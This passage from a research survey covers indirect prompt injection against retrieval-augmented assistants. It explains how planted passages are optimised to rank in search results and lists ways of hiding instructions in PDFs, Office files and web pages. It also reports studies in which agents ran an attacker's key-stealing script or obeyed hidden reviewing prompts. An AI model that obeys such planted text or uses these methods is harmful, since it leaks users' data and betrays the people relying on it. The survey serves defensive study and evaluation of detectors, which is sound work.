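But the check doesn't block hostile text that the user is allowed to read. The Slack user was allowed to read both the public message and the private key, and the Jira engineer could read both the ticket and the internal data. In a public help centre, everyone is allowed to read every passage, so the check excludes nothing.

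Slack could have limited the search to channels the user had joined. This would have kept the attacker's one-member channel out of the answer, but it would also have excluded useful discussions in other public channels, which are a major reason to search a whole workspace.

For tickets, checking who can read the output as well as who asked for it would help. If the assistant could use only material that the ticket's author may read, it would have no internal data to write into the reply, but an engineer could no longer have it draft a reply from internal notes. This check would not have protected the Slack user, because Slack AI showed its answer only to that user and the key leaked through the link.

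Any such check also depends on up-to-date records. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an owner who shares a confidential file by mistake and quickly withdraws access. Copilot may have indexed the file in the meantime and could still reveal its contents. They measured this risk only for deletion. Copilot went on using a genuine document for about 164 seconds after the owner deleted it, or about 183 seconds if the owner removed the text but kept the file. A system can reduce the risk by checking the original file's current permissions each time it retrieves a passage, though this makes every search slower.

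## How a planted passage gets selected by search

After an attacker gets a passage into a mailbox, a shared drive or a knowledge base, a search still has to return it for somebody's question. In EchoLeak and the Gemini tests, researchers managed this with ordinary headings and file names, but they didn't report how often it worked. Other researchers have measured how hard this step is and how much an attacker gains by writing the passage for the search as well as for the model.

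### The top-K condition

An embedding search usually scores passages by cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding p,

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖).

Here q · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

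With top-K retrieval, a planted passage enters the context only if its similarity to the question exceeds that of all but at most K − 1 clean passages. In other words, it has to beat the clean passage that ranks Kth:

sim(q, planted passage) > sim(q, Kth best clean passage).

In an invented example with K = 3, an employee asks about parental leave, and the company's three best passages score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75. A bare instruction to find a confidential file has little to do with parental leave, so it scores 0.41 and stays out of the context. The attacker then puts the same instruction under an opening about notice periods for parental leave. The new passage scores 0.78, so it ranks third and replaces the passage that scored 0.75.

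When search returns the K best matches, a planted passage only has to match the query better than the Kth-best clean passage. A larger K makes this easier, though it also puts more clean text beside the planted passage. An attacker can also plant several passages and take several of the K places.

### PoisonedRAG: one part for the search, one for the model

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. They set two conditions for a planted passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks in the top K for the question. The generation condition is that a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer.

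These conditions can conflict, because a passage that just repeats the question is an excellent match but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. In the simpler version of the attack, the part meant for the search was the question itself, and the part meant for the model was about 30 words of plausible false text that GPT-4 wrote. This version requires no access to the search system or to the model that answers.

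PoisonedRAG tested the attack on three standard collections: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS MARCO (8,841,823). The test used 100 questions per collection, with five passages planted for each question, and the search returned the top five results. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the false answer supported by the planted passages appeared 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. On a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were between 94% and 100%.

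The results on Natural Questions show what each part contributes:

| What the planted passages contained | Share of the five places they took | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false text only | 48% | 69% |
| The question inside an instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false text | 96% | 97% |

A planted passage doesn't always need a part written to match the search. On HotpotQA, the false text alone took 99% of the places in the search results and the attack succeeded every time, apparently because that text was already close enough to the question.

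The attack succeeds most often when five planted passages can fill all five search results, giving the attacker control of nearly everything the model reads. Chang and colleagues later repeated the attack on Natural Questions with a single planted passage and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The search returned the passage 99% of the time, but the attack succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with the 97% Zou and colleagues had reported for the same model with five planted passages. Most of that difference must come from the genuine passages retrieved alongside the planted one.

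The original study tested PaLM 2 and other models that are now outdated. In a newer test, *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gave five models a context with five harmless documents and two planted ones that explained things like how to switch off a login check. GPT-5.3 relayed usable attack instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that newer models still repeat harmful content once a search has retrieved it.

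### A short opening that carries any instruction

Unlike PoisonedRAG's false text, an instruction to send somebody's files to a stranger is not about the question. This explains why bare instructions never reached the top five results in Chang and colleagues' tests on 11 collections. The researchers looked for a short opening that would make any payload rank highly.

To find an opening, a program generates random strings of tokens, puts each one in front of the payload, and gets the embedding of the result from the same kind of service that the target uses. It keeps the strings that bring the passage closest to the target question and generates a new batch in which their tokens are more common. After enough rounds, most of the strings match the question well. The attacker needs to know the question and have access to the embedding model, but doesn't need to see the collection or the model's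 internal workings. With the commercial embedding services the team tested, finding one opening cost between $0.21 and $0.76.

Finding an opening that is certain to beat a given score can be extremely hard in the worst case, so the method looks for one that is close to the best. In many embedding models, each token contributes to the text's embedding and the order often matters little, so the program can improve the tokens at different positions largely independently.

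For each collection, the team took 100 questions and planted one item per question. This table gives the share of questions for which the item reached the top five, with openings of three lengths:

| Collection | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
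| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

With ten tokens, the retrieval rate was above 97% on eight of the 11 collections. Copying words from the question into the opening worked less well at the same length, and reached only about 20% on ArguAna. A general introduction to the company, which Cohen and colleagues used for their email worm, was almost never retrieved in this setting.

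Larger or newer embedding models gave no protection. The researchers tried eight of them on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, including commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the attack's success rate was close to 100% on all of them. The attack also worked when the query was a picture. In a small test with 20 images and 25,000 captions, five planted tokens were enough to put the hostile caption at the top of the search results every time.

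### Competition from clean passages

The differences between collections depended on how well the clean passages matched the question, which Chang and colleagues call corpus competition. They measured it by the question's similarity to the fifth-best clean passage, which the planted passage has to beat. Collection size didn't explain the differences, since ten tokens still succeeded 99.8% of the time on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents.

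On MS MARCO, this passage's score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On NFCorpus, it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In the invented example above, the planted passage scored 0.78 and was selected because the third clean passage scored only 0.75. It would not have been selected if the third clean passage had scored 0.80.

A company therefore gets some protection on subjects its documents cover thoroughly. The easiest targets are probably questions the collection hardly answers, such as one about a product fault nobody has written up yet. Competing documents are still a weak defence against a patient attacker, because on MS MARCO and ArguAna, openings of around 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%.

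### What the attacker has to know

The near-perfect results are for openings tuned on the same embedding model that the target uses. When Chang and colleagues tuned openings on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and used them against OpenAI's, only 10% reached the top five. Openings transferred well within the Qwen family. Those tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses would do best to start with OpenAI's.

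Thornton found a similar divide in a case study on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Search never returned planted documents that he had optimised for other collections, but it always returned those he optimised with the target's own embedding model, in first or second place. This covered only three scenarios.

The position of the opening can matter too. With most models, an opening tuned for the start of the text still worked more than half the time when the researchers moved it elsewhere. But with OpenAI's model, moving it 20 tokens into the text cut the success rate from 80% to almost zero. Software that adds a title or a sender's name to the front of each chunk might therefore block some attacks by accident. An attacker who expects this can tune the opening for its new position. Openings tuned for the end of the text reached a 60% success rate on OpenAI's model.

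A larger assumption is that the attacker knows the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a passage that contains the question, the correct answer and a false answer, and states that the correct answer is out of date. The model still answers correctly when a different question draws on the same fact. The paper proposes using a language model to write the false claim as coherent background knowledge, so that it can also affect related questions.

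Other attackers may aim at a whole subject. RAG spraying covered many topics in one email, and some of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey optimise passages against a sample of likely questions. An attacker who doesn't mind which employee of a company they reach, or when, can pick a question that someone there is bound to ask eventually.

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who doesn't need to guess the user's question because they can change it. The attacker plants passages about one subject and also adds a hidden ending on that subject to whatever the user types, for example through a compromised browser plugin. The search then returns the planted passages for any question. The average success rate was about 98%, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG. But this attack requires far more access than sending an email or filing a ticket. Someone who can rewrite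 an employee's questions can attack the model directly, so the result is weak evidence of what outsiders can do by planting text alone.

### Agents that write their own searches

An agent often turns the user's request into its own search terms, so an attacker who guesses the question exactly may still not guess the search. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that chose its own searches. The attack's success rate fell sharply, to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, but these rates are still high enough to be a serious problem.

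Chang and colleagues met the same difficulty in a test on real Enron emails. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten likely questions from one employee's mail, such as how to confirm a deal with a broker, and planted one email for each question. The assistants often shortened or reworded the questions before searching. With GPT-4o, emails that simply repeated the original question reached the top five results only 56% of the time in one of the five tasks, but always did in the other four. Emails with an optimised opening reached the top five in nearly every trial of every task.

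Rewriting the question therefore hurts a passage that simply copies the question more than one that opens with tokens matching the question's general meaning. However, the evidence is thin, since it is limited to ten questions in one mailbox and models from 2024. An agent that runs several quite different searches for each request might be harder to predict, or it might give the attacker more chances to have the passage retrieved.

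### When the agent ran the attacker's code

The Enron test also followed the planted email past the search. In the most serious task, the user asked for a summary of the emails on a subject. The planted email posed as an error notice from IT support, and told the assistant to run a supplied script before it could read any mail. The script sent out a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. (The researchers used a dummy key and their own machine.)

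GPT-4o ran the script in 2 to 4% of trials when one agent did all the work. In a multi-agent system, where a coordinating agent gave tasks to others that searched mail, wrote code or ran it, the rate was 72% with the optimised opening and 80% when the email also contained the user's question.

Chang and colleagues think the division of labour explains the jump. The agent that ran the code received it from another agent and saw neither the email nor the user's question, so it had little to indicate that the code was malicious. This is plausible, but they also adapted the payload to the multi-agent system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. GPT-4o-mini behaved differently. With an optimised opening, it ran the script in 22 to 26% of single-agent trials and 36 to 42% of multi-agent trials.

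GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the 80% should not be read as a rate for current assistants. The warning about system design may stay relevant longer. Dividing work among agents is a common safety measure, and OpenClaw's developers recommend a version of it for reading untrusted mail. This division can backfire if one agent passes a stranger's text to the next as an ordinary task.

A single GPT-4o agent was cautious about openly suspicious content, such as the script or text telling it to spread a worm. It was much less cautious about routine email tasks. When the planted email told it to send a survey link to all the user's contacts, it did so in more than 90% of trials. An assistant that is cautious about suspicious content may therefore still carry out a harmful request that looks like office work.

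### Adding keyword search

Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank passages by embeddings. They acknowledge that they did not test hybrid search, which many products use, or reranking, in which a second step reorders the results. Either might weaken the attack.

Hybrid search combines embeddings with keyword search, usually through a formula called BM25, which rewards passages that contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight. Thornton rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combined them as

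score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score,

with α setting the balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 0.5 and a planted passage scores 1.0 on embeddings but 0.1 on keywords. Its total is 0.55, and a clean passage with 0.8 and 0.7 beats it with 0.75. If the attacker copies the question into the passage, it might score 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 0.95.

Thornton's attack used pairs of documents, one of them mostly harmless, and a pair counted as retrieved only if both documents reached the top five results. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security forum, 19 of 50 pairs (38%) were retrieved with embeddings alone and none with hybrid search. In a smaller test, with 25 trials at each setting, he optimised the documents for both kinds of score that hybrid search combines, and between 20% and 44% of the pairs were retrieved.

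He recommends hybrid search as a first line of defence, but on a sample of Wikipedia articles, all 25 pairs came back under every setting, with or without keywords. He counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which might give them away. That wouldn't matter to an attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible. The attack is also harder than planting a single email because it needs two documents to arrive together.

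Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested single documents and found much less protection. Each planted document contained the full question followed by text from a set of injection attacks. Under hybrid search, one such document reached the top ten results for every question on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, and for 88.9% of questions on NFCorpus. They measured only what the search returned, not how often a model would have obeyed the planted text.

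The attacker could succeed with only part of the question. For longer questions on SciFact, the researchers planted five documents containing just two of the question's important words, chosen at random. At least one of the five reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, rising to 89.5% with four words.

Keyword search ranks a passage lower if it matches the query only by embedding, and higher if it repeats the user's words. Chang and colleagues' most effective email contained both an optimised opening and the question, so it has a good chance of also ranking well in a hybrid search, though neither study tested this. Sung and colleagues' hybrid search also used latent semantic analysis, an older technique, instead of a modern embedding model. When they tested a modern model separately, without keywords, the planted documents reached the top ten for nearly every question.

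### Reranking the results

Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a reranking method that favours passages unlike those it has already chosen. It didn't change how often planted documents got into the context. The method starts by choosing the most relevant passage, so it can't remove a planted passage that already ranks first. It might reduce the number of near-identical passages one attacker gets into the context, but one is often enough for an injection.

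Chang and colleagues had a different kind of reranker in mind, a language model that reads the question and a passage together and judges how well the passage answers the question. Such a model might give a low rank to a jumble of related words followed by an instruction. But it might give a high rank to a fluent passage that answers the question and ends with an instruction. It is also another model that an attacker can try to fool.

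Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, propose a reranker for embedding searches that is designed to resist planted passages and needs no extra training. They report that it improves resistance across several collections and attacks, including attacks adapted to evade it, with a good balance between resistance and useful results. Ranking planted passages lower would help against both false statements and instructions, because it happens before the model reads either.

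Sung and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that rejects any document containing too many of the question's words. It removed every copy of the full question when set to reject documents with at least 95% of the weighted words. An attacker can stay below that threshold by copying fewer words, and a stricter threshold can sharply reduce the quality of legitimate results. Many help pages use a customer's question as their heading, so such a rule would tend to reject them.

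### Paraphrasing, perplexity and masking

A system could defend against a passage tuned to one wording of a question by rewording the question before it searches. Zou and colleagues found that this lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. In Chang and colleagues' tests of rewording, the planted item still reached the top five results more than 90% of the time on eight collections. The defense worked best on TREC-COVID, where the rate fell to about 44%. When Chang and colleagues tuned the item's opening on several rewordings and tested it on others, the attack recovered on every collection.

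A filter can also look for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Jumbled words usually score high. On FiQA, the planted texts averaged 154.1 and the clean ones 46.6. Chang and colleagues then repeated the planted text within the same document, and its average fell to 14.4, because a model easily predicts words it has just seen. A filter that also rejected very repetitive text might catch this trick, but they didn't test one. PoisonedRAG's passages are ordinary sentences, and Zou and colleagues couldn't filter them out by perplexity without rejecting many clean texts too. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

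Token masking blanks out parts of a document to try to remove the words that make it rank highly. Masking ten random tokens left the attack's success rate at 100% on FiQA. Masking the exact tokens of the passage's opening reduced it, but a defender would have to know which tokens those were. Many were common words such as "business", and with most embedding models the attacker could scatter them through the text.

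Thornton suggests watching what a document does instead of how it reads. For each document d, his measure compares how often searches return it for sensitive questions and for harmless ones:

QPD(d) = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals).

A document that appears 18 times for questions about bypassing logins and twice for anything else would score 18/20 = 0.9, and a score near 1 is a reason to inspect it. The measure doesn't depend on the document having odd wording, but a legitimate guide to resetting administrator passwords would probably score high as well. A planted email that turns up for every subject would score low. The system also needs a record of past searches, so it can't stop a passage the first time someone retrieves it.

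Xu and colleagues see a general weakness in the 12 retrieval-stage defences they survey. Many of the filters assume that planted text looks abnormal, but recent attacks use fluent text that fits the collection. Other defences, such as ReliabilityRAG, look for a consistent majority among the retrieved passages. They assume that the attacker's passages are a minority, but PoisonedRAG's made up 96% of the passages retrieved on Natural Questions. A majority check also does little against an instruction that doesn't contradict the other passages, such as the request for a bank password in the refund example.

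## Text hidden by styling and markup

When attackers expect someone to look at the email or document before the model processes it, they hide the instructions, commonly by writing them in white on a white page. The EchoLeak email needed no concealment because the employee had no reason to read it.

White text can be hidden from a person but not from a model because the two receive different versions of the file. A browser, PDF reader or word processor displays the file using the colours, sizes and positions stored in it. An assistant usually gets its text from an extractor, a program that collects the characters in the file and passes them on without the styling, so the model receives white text the same way it receives black text.

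Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes the choices an extractor makes: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply the display rules, and how to order text that the page lays out in two dimensions. Any of these choices can make the text the model receives differ from what a person sees. For example, a spreadsheet can store 1,000,000 in a cell but display figures in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested extracted the stored 1,000,000. That file isn't an indirect prompt injection, because it contains no hidden text or instructions, but an attacker can use the same mismatch between extracted and displayed text to deliver one.

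### Ways to hide a sentence

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists methods for PDFs and web pages, and Li covers Office files. Between them, an attacker has these options:

- The text can match the background or be fully transparent.
- It can be so small that it looks like a speck or a thin line, or have a size of zero.
- It can lie outside the visible page or slide, or underneath an image.
- The file can mark it as not displayed. Web pages, PDF layers, Word text and Excel rows all have such a setting.
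- It can sit in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers don't show.
- It can sit in metadata, such as the description attached to a web page or the name of a shape on a slide.
- It can sit in a presentation's speaker notes, or in alternative text, which describes an image for people who can't see it.

An altered font can also display a blank space or a different letter in place of the character stored in the file. All these methods hide ordinary letters, whereas Unicode tag characters need no styling because most software doesn't display them.

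Several of these methods are in use on the public web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google and the security firm Forcepoint found instructions for AI agents in one-pixel type, nearly transparent text, elements marked as hidden, comments and metadata. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The article doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase doesn't show how common they are.

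### What reaches the model on each route

The HTML version of an email can hide text in nearly all the ways a web page can. If the assistant's software passes the raw HTML to the model, the model receives all the hidden text, including comments. If the software strips out the tags and keeps the text between them, the model still receives white and tiny text, because only the tags made it invisible. To remove that text, a cleaning program has to work out what a reader would see. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, includes an optional cleaning step of this kind that removes hidden and off-screen text.

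An assistant that reads an email's plain-text version avoids the HTML styling, but the attacker can put the payload in the plain text instead, as in the password-expiry email of August 2025.

Whether hidden text in a shared document reaches the model depends on the program that turns the file into text. Li put unique marker words in many parts of Office files, ran ten widely used extractors and looked for the markers in the output. Text from 19 kinds of place that a person doesn't see in the normal view (ten in PowerPoint, five in Excel and four in Word) got through at least one extractor. Markitdown passed on nine of the PowerPoint kinds, including speaker notes, alternative text, hidden slides and text outside the slide. Docling passed on four.

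The text extracted from a PDF also depends on the tool. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, skipped text in a switched-off layer and text beyond the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could read both in August 2025. A security team that checked such a file with pdftotext would have missed the hidden text.

A connector can add another conversion, because the assistant may fetch an exported copy of the file instead of the original. A plain-text export of a presentation might include speaker notes that a PDF of the slides leaves out. Instructions in speaker notes reached Gemini in HiddenLayer's 2024 tests, and instructions in tiny white text reached ChatGPT in the 2025 AgentFlayer attack.

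In October 2026 Li gave eight current products a Word report that contained a false claim about a security certification, in text marked as hidden. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and two coding agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, repeated the claim in all ten trials. Claude Code repeated it in two, and ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never did. Products from the same company could differ widely. Across five kinds of misleading document, Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%.

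Li then gave text from one extractor directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and all three repeated the hidden claim every time. The software that prepared the file therefore seems to have mattered more than the model. But these documents contained false statements, not instructions, and a model that repeats a false statement may still refuse an instruction. Ten trials with one document are also weak evidence of what would happen with other documents.

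Text extraction discards styling, so a sentence hidden in white type in a supplier's PDF looks like any other sentence in the knowledge base's index. To discover that it was hidden, an administrator would have to compare the index with the PDF, which is impossible if the company keeps only the extracted text.

*Confundo* (2026) demonstrates this with a web page, as a way for site owners to stop others from using their content. The page's source marked the added text as not displayed, so the page looked the same with and without it, but the text stopped a RAG system from answering questions about the page correctly. A search can also return hidden text because legitimate text in the same chunk matches the query.

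Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found white and tiny text in résumé PDFs that a recruiting software company had stored. Ordinary extraction tools returned this text with the rest of each résumé (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*).

The table below combines these results with cases from earlier sections. Cells marked "inferred" are based on how the format works rather than on a test of that route.

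| Technique | Email | Shared document | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colour or tiny type | Depends on the version read; hidden text reached Gemini's email summaries in 2025 | Usually survives; AgentFlayer's text reached ChatGPT, and white Word text got through in Li's tests | Survives ordinary extraction, as in the résumés of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Off-page or covered text | Depends on cleaning (inferred) | Depends; pdftotext dropped text that ChatGPT read, as Murray found | Depends; the optional cleaning in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* removes off-screen text |
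| Marked as not displayed | Depends on cleaning (inferred) | Depends; two Word extractors passed on hidden text in Li's tests | Survived in *Confundo*; cleaning can remove it |
| Comments | Survive in raw HTML (inferred from the 2023 attack on Bing Chat) | Depends; some extractors pass on Excel cell comments, according to Li | Depends on the extractor (inferred); Help Net Security reports attempts but no results |
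| Metadata | Depends; Gmail's interface passes on the subject but not the raw authentication headers | Depends; some extractors pass on shape names, as Li found | Depends; *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* extracts the titles and descriptions in SVG images |
| Speaker notes and alternative text | Alternative text depends on cleaning (inferred); speaker notes arrive only in attachments | Depends; markitdown passed on both in Li's tests | Depends on the extractor (inferred from the same tests) |

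### When the model sees the page as an image

Some systems turn each page into an image for the model to read, so white text on a white page is invisible to the model too. Li compared this approach with text extraction in Notion, a document app that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only the extracted text and were fooled by all five kinds of misleading document in every trial. Grok 4.6 also used the rendered page and was never fooled. GLM-5.3 used the rendered page only for a manual with its safety limit in the footer, which was the only kind of document it got right.

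The main objection to reading documents as images is cost. Li estimates that it costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text, which is a lot for a company with a large collection to index.

An image also doesn't guarantee that the model sees what a person sees. Murray used optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, and found that it could read almost-white letters on a white page. He had to blur faint areas to bring what the software could read closer to what a person can. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an attacker can put instructions in the pixels of a page, where a detector that checks only the file's embedded text will miss them.

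Many systems combine text extraction with OCR. If they only add the two results together, the model may get hidden text from extraction and text in pictures from OCR. Using both protects against hidden text only if the software compares the results and acts on the differences.

### Hidden text in résumés

In the largest count of hidden text in real use, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés that hireEZ, a recruiting software company, collected between 2019 and 2025. They flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. The rate was 1.19% for résumés from an applicant-matching product and 0.91% for those from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

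But more than 90% of the flagged résumés hid lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert rather than instructions to the model. The researchers call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection. If only instructions count, their percentages imply about 139 cases, or 0.07% of all the résumés.

Applicants were also hiding keywords before employers used language models. In the applicant-tracking data, the rate was already 0.6–0.8% between 2019 and 2023. It peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, although the researchers write that the practice has increased over the past one to two years. They do estimate that the number of such résumés in the matching product kept growing, because more people applied.

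They describe 1% as a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't really support that. They ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés. The detector behind the 1% figure flagged 793, and manual checks suggest that about 683 of those were real. The other detector found 41 more, for a total of 724. Both detectors may have missed others, but the team checked only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had passed. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the 1% could be too high or too low.

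The study didn't test whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview. In controlled experiments described in *ResumeShield* (2026), added self-promotion raised a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them did it, but the advantage collapsed once the practice became common.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. The researchers hoped that reviewers would give the papers to a chatbot. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 papers containing them. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three outlined in detail the praise to include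 and the trivial weaknesses to mention.

The count is a minimum, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit for review and remove them before posting the paper publicly. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules on AI use. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

Conference organisers have since used hidden instructions themselves. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, hid them in the papers it sent out for review in 2026. The instructions tell a chatbot to use certain phrases, which reveal that a reviewer has uploaded the paper.

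The evidence on whether the authors' instructions worked is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them and found that the model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. The model gave a positive review, but it had also done so without the instruction. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues found much higher rates in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (2026). In 5,600 tests on conference papers from before November 2022, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more effect than later ones. According to Search Engine Journal, the team's July 2026 study in *Scientometrics* covered 42,000 outputs from 100 papers. Instructions to write a positive review, refuse the task or send the reviewer to a web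 address each worked more than 98% of the time.

A positive review is weak evidence that a hidden instruction worked if the chatbot tends to be generous anyway. The refusals and web addresses are better evidence, because a chatbot is unlikely to produce them by chance. These studies suggest that a hidden instruction can control a review if it is well written and the reviewer makes a general request, but some of the prompts found in real papers may have had no effect.

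### Hidden instructions in court

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion containing instructions, in white three-point type, for any AI model that processed the document to agree with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed too much white space on the page and looked more closely. The judge wrote that the court system didn't use AI to review documents.

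404 Media then gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the white text and ignored it. The text had evidently survived extraction, but its wording was crude enough for the model to recognise. This was a single test, and models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't very reliable.

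On 6 August the judge banned the man from filing electronically. The law firm Alston & Bird says the judge objected to the concealment itself, comparing it to a private message to the court that the other side can't answer. The man told 404 Media that he had been auditing the court's use of AI.

He also argued that using paper wouldn't necessarily stop the trick, because a court might scan a page with pale grey text on it. Unlike white text, pale grey text prints, and Murray's tests show that OCR can pick up letters too faint for people to notice.

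Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports an earlier case in Brazil, in which a court fined two lawyers for white text telling its AI tools not to challenge their petition. According to Alston & Bird, the court's own AI tool caught them.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Defenders can look for hidden text with software that renders the page, reads what is visible, and compares that with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extraction may have been hidden.

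Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages that resemble entries in a list of known hidden prompts. It then makes an image of the area where each passage should appear and runs OCR on it. If OCR doesn't find the suspicious words, the tool reports them. Checking only small areas saves time and avoids false alarms from papers that openly discuss prompt injection.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text in résumés. The faster one flags text by its type size, contrast with the background and amount of visible ink, then uses a language model to judge whether the flagged text looks like deliberate manipulation. The slower one uses a vision model to compare the page images with the full extracted text and identify what is missing from the images.

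Li's tool, Prism, uses an Office file's display rules to determine what a person would see. It can report where an extractor's output differs from that, or replace the extractor so that the model gets only the visible text. It renders the page only when the rules aren't enough to show what is visible, for example when text boxes overlap.

| Detector | False alarms | Known misses | Time per document |
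|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint (Murray) | 3 in 3,257 conference papers (0.09%) | 0 of 113 real documents with hidden prompts | 68 seconds for a conference paper |
| Rules plus language model (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | About 14% of alarms, or 0.18% of clean résumés | 41 | 1.35 seconds |
| Vision model (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | About 7% of alarms, or 0.07% of clean résumés | About 166 | 25 seconds |
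| Prism (Li) | 5 in 193 ordinary Office files (2.6%) | 0 of 28 additional attack files when replacing the extractor | 0.5 milliseconds, or 12 seconds with rendering |

The percentages for clean résumés and the 166 misses are estimates from the study's manual checks. Decorative text and leftover watermarks triggered false alarms from the rules, while the vision model sometimes misclassified visible text as hidden.

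PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it looks, because Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for well-known prompt phrases, and the tool looks for similar phrases. It would probably miss an instruction with unusual wording, and it isn't designed to find hidden lists of skills. It found no real hidden prompts in the conference papers, although the organisers had reported finding some in accepted papers. Their authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

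Detectors that read only the wording did much worse on résumés. In a test set of 10,000 résumés with 100 known cases, two general prompt injection detectors found 5% and 7% of the cases. DataSentinel, which had missed most of the MemGhost emails, found 87%, but it flagged nearly every résumé, and fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

How easily hidden text can be detected depends on the format. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports that signs of hidden text are rare in ordinary PDFs. Its check for fonts that don't match their characters was less useful, because the software many scientists use to write papers often produces odd but harmless fonts. All 30 font alarms that the researchers inspected were false.

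Invisible text is normal in Office files. Li examined 2,229 ordinary files and found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, hidden text in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. People would soon ignore a rule that flagged all of these. Removing this content before the model reads the file would stop instructions hidden there, but a user who wants a summary of a presentation may need the speaker notes, and an analyst may need the hidden sheet.

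Attackers can also use text that is technically visible. Li found that half-point type got past Prism's display rules but hasn't yet tested whether the rendering step would catch it.

### Where hiding adds little

Attackers hide text so that people won't notice it. A model that follows an instruction in white type would usually follow it in black type too, because the extracted text is identical. Hiding the text therefore helps the attacker only if a person is likely to read the page and object. For example, a recruiter may read the résumé, and a user who asks for a summary of an email may have it open on the screen.

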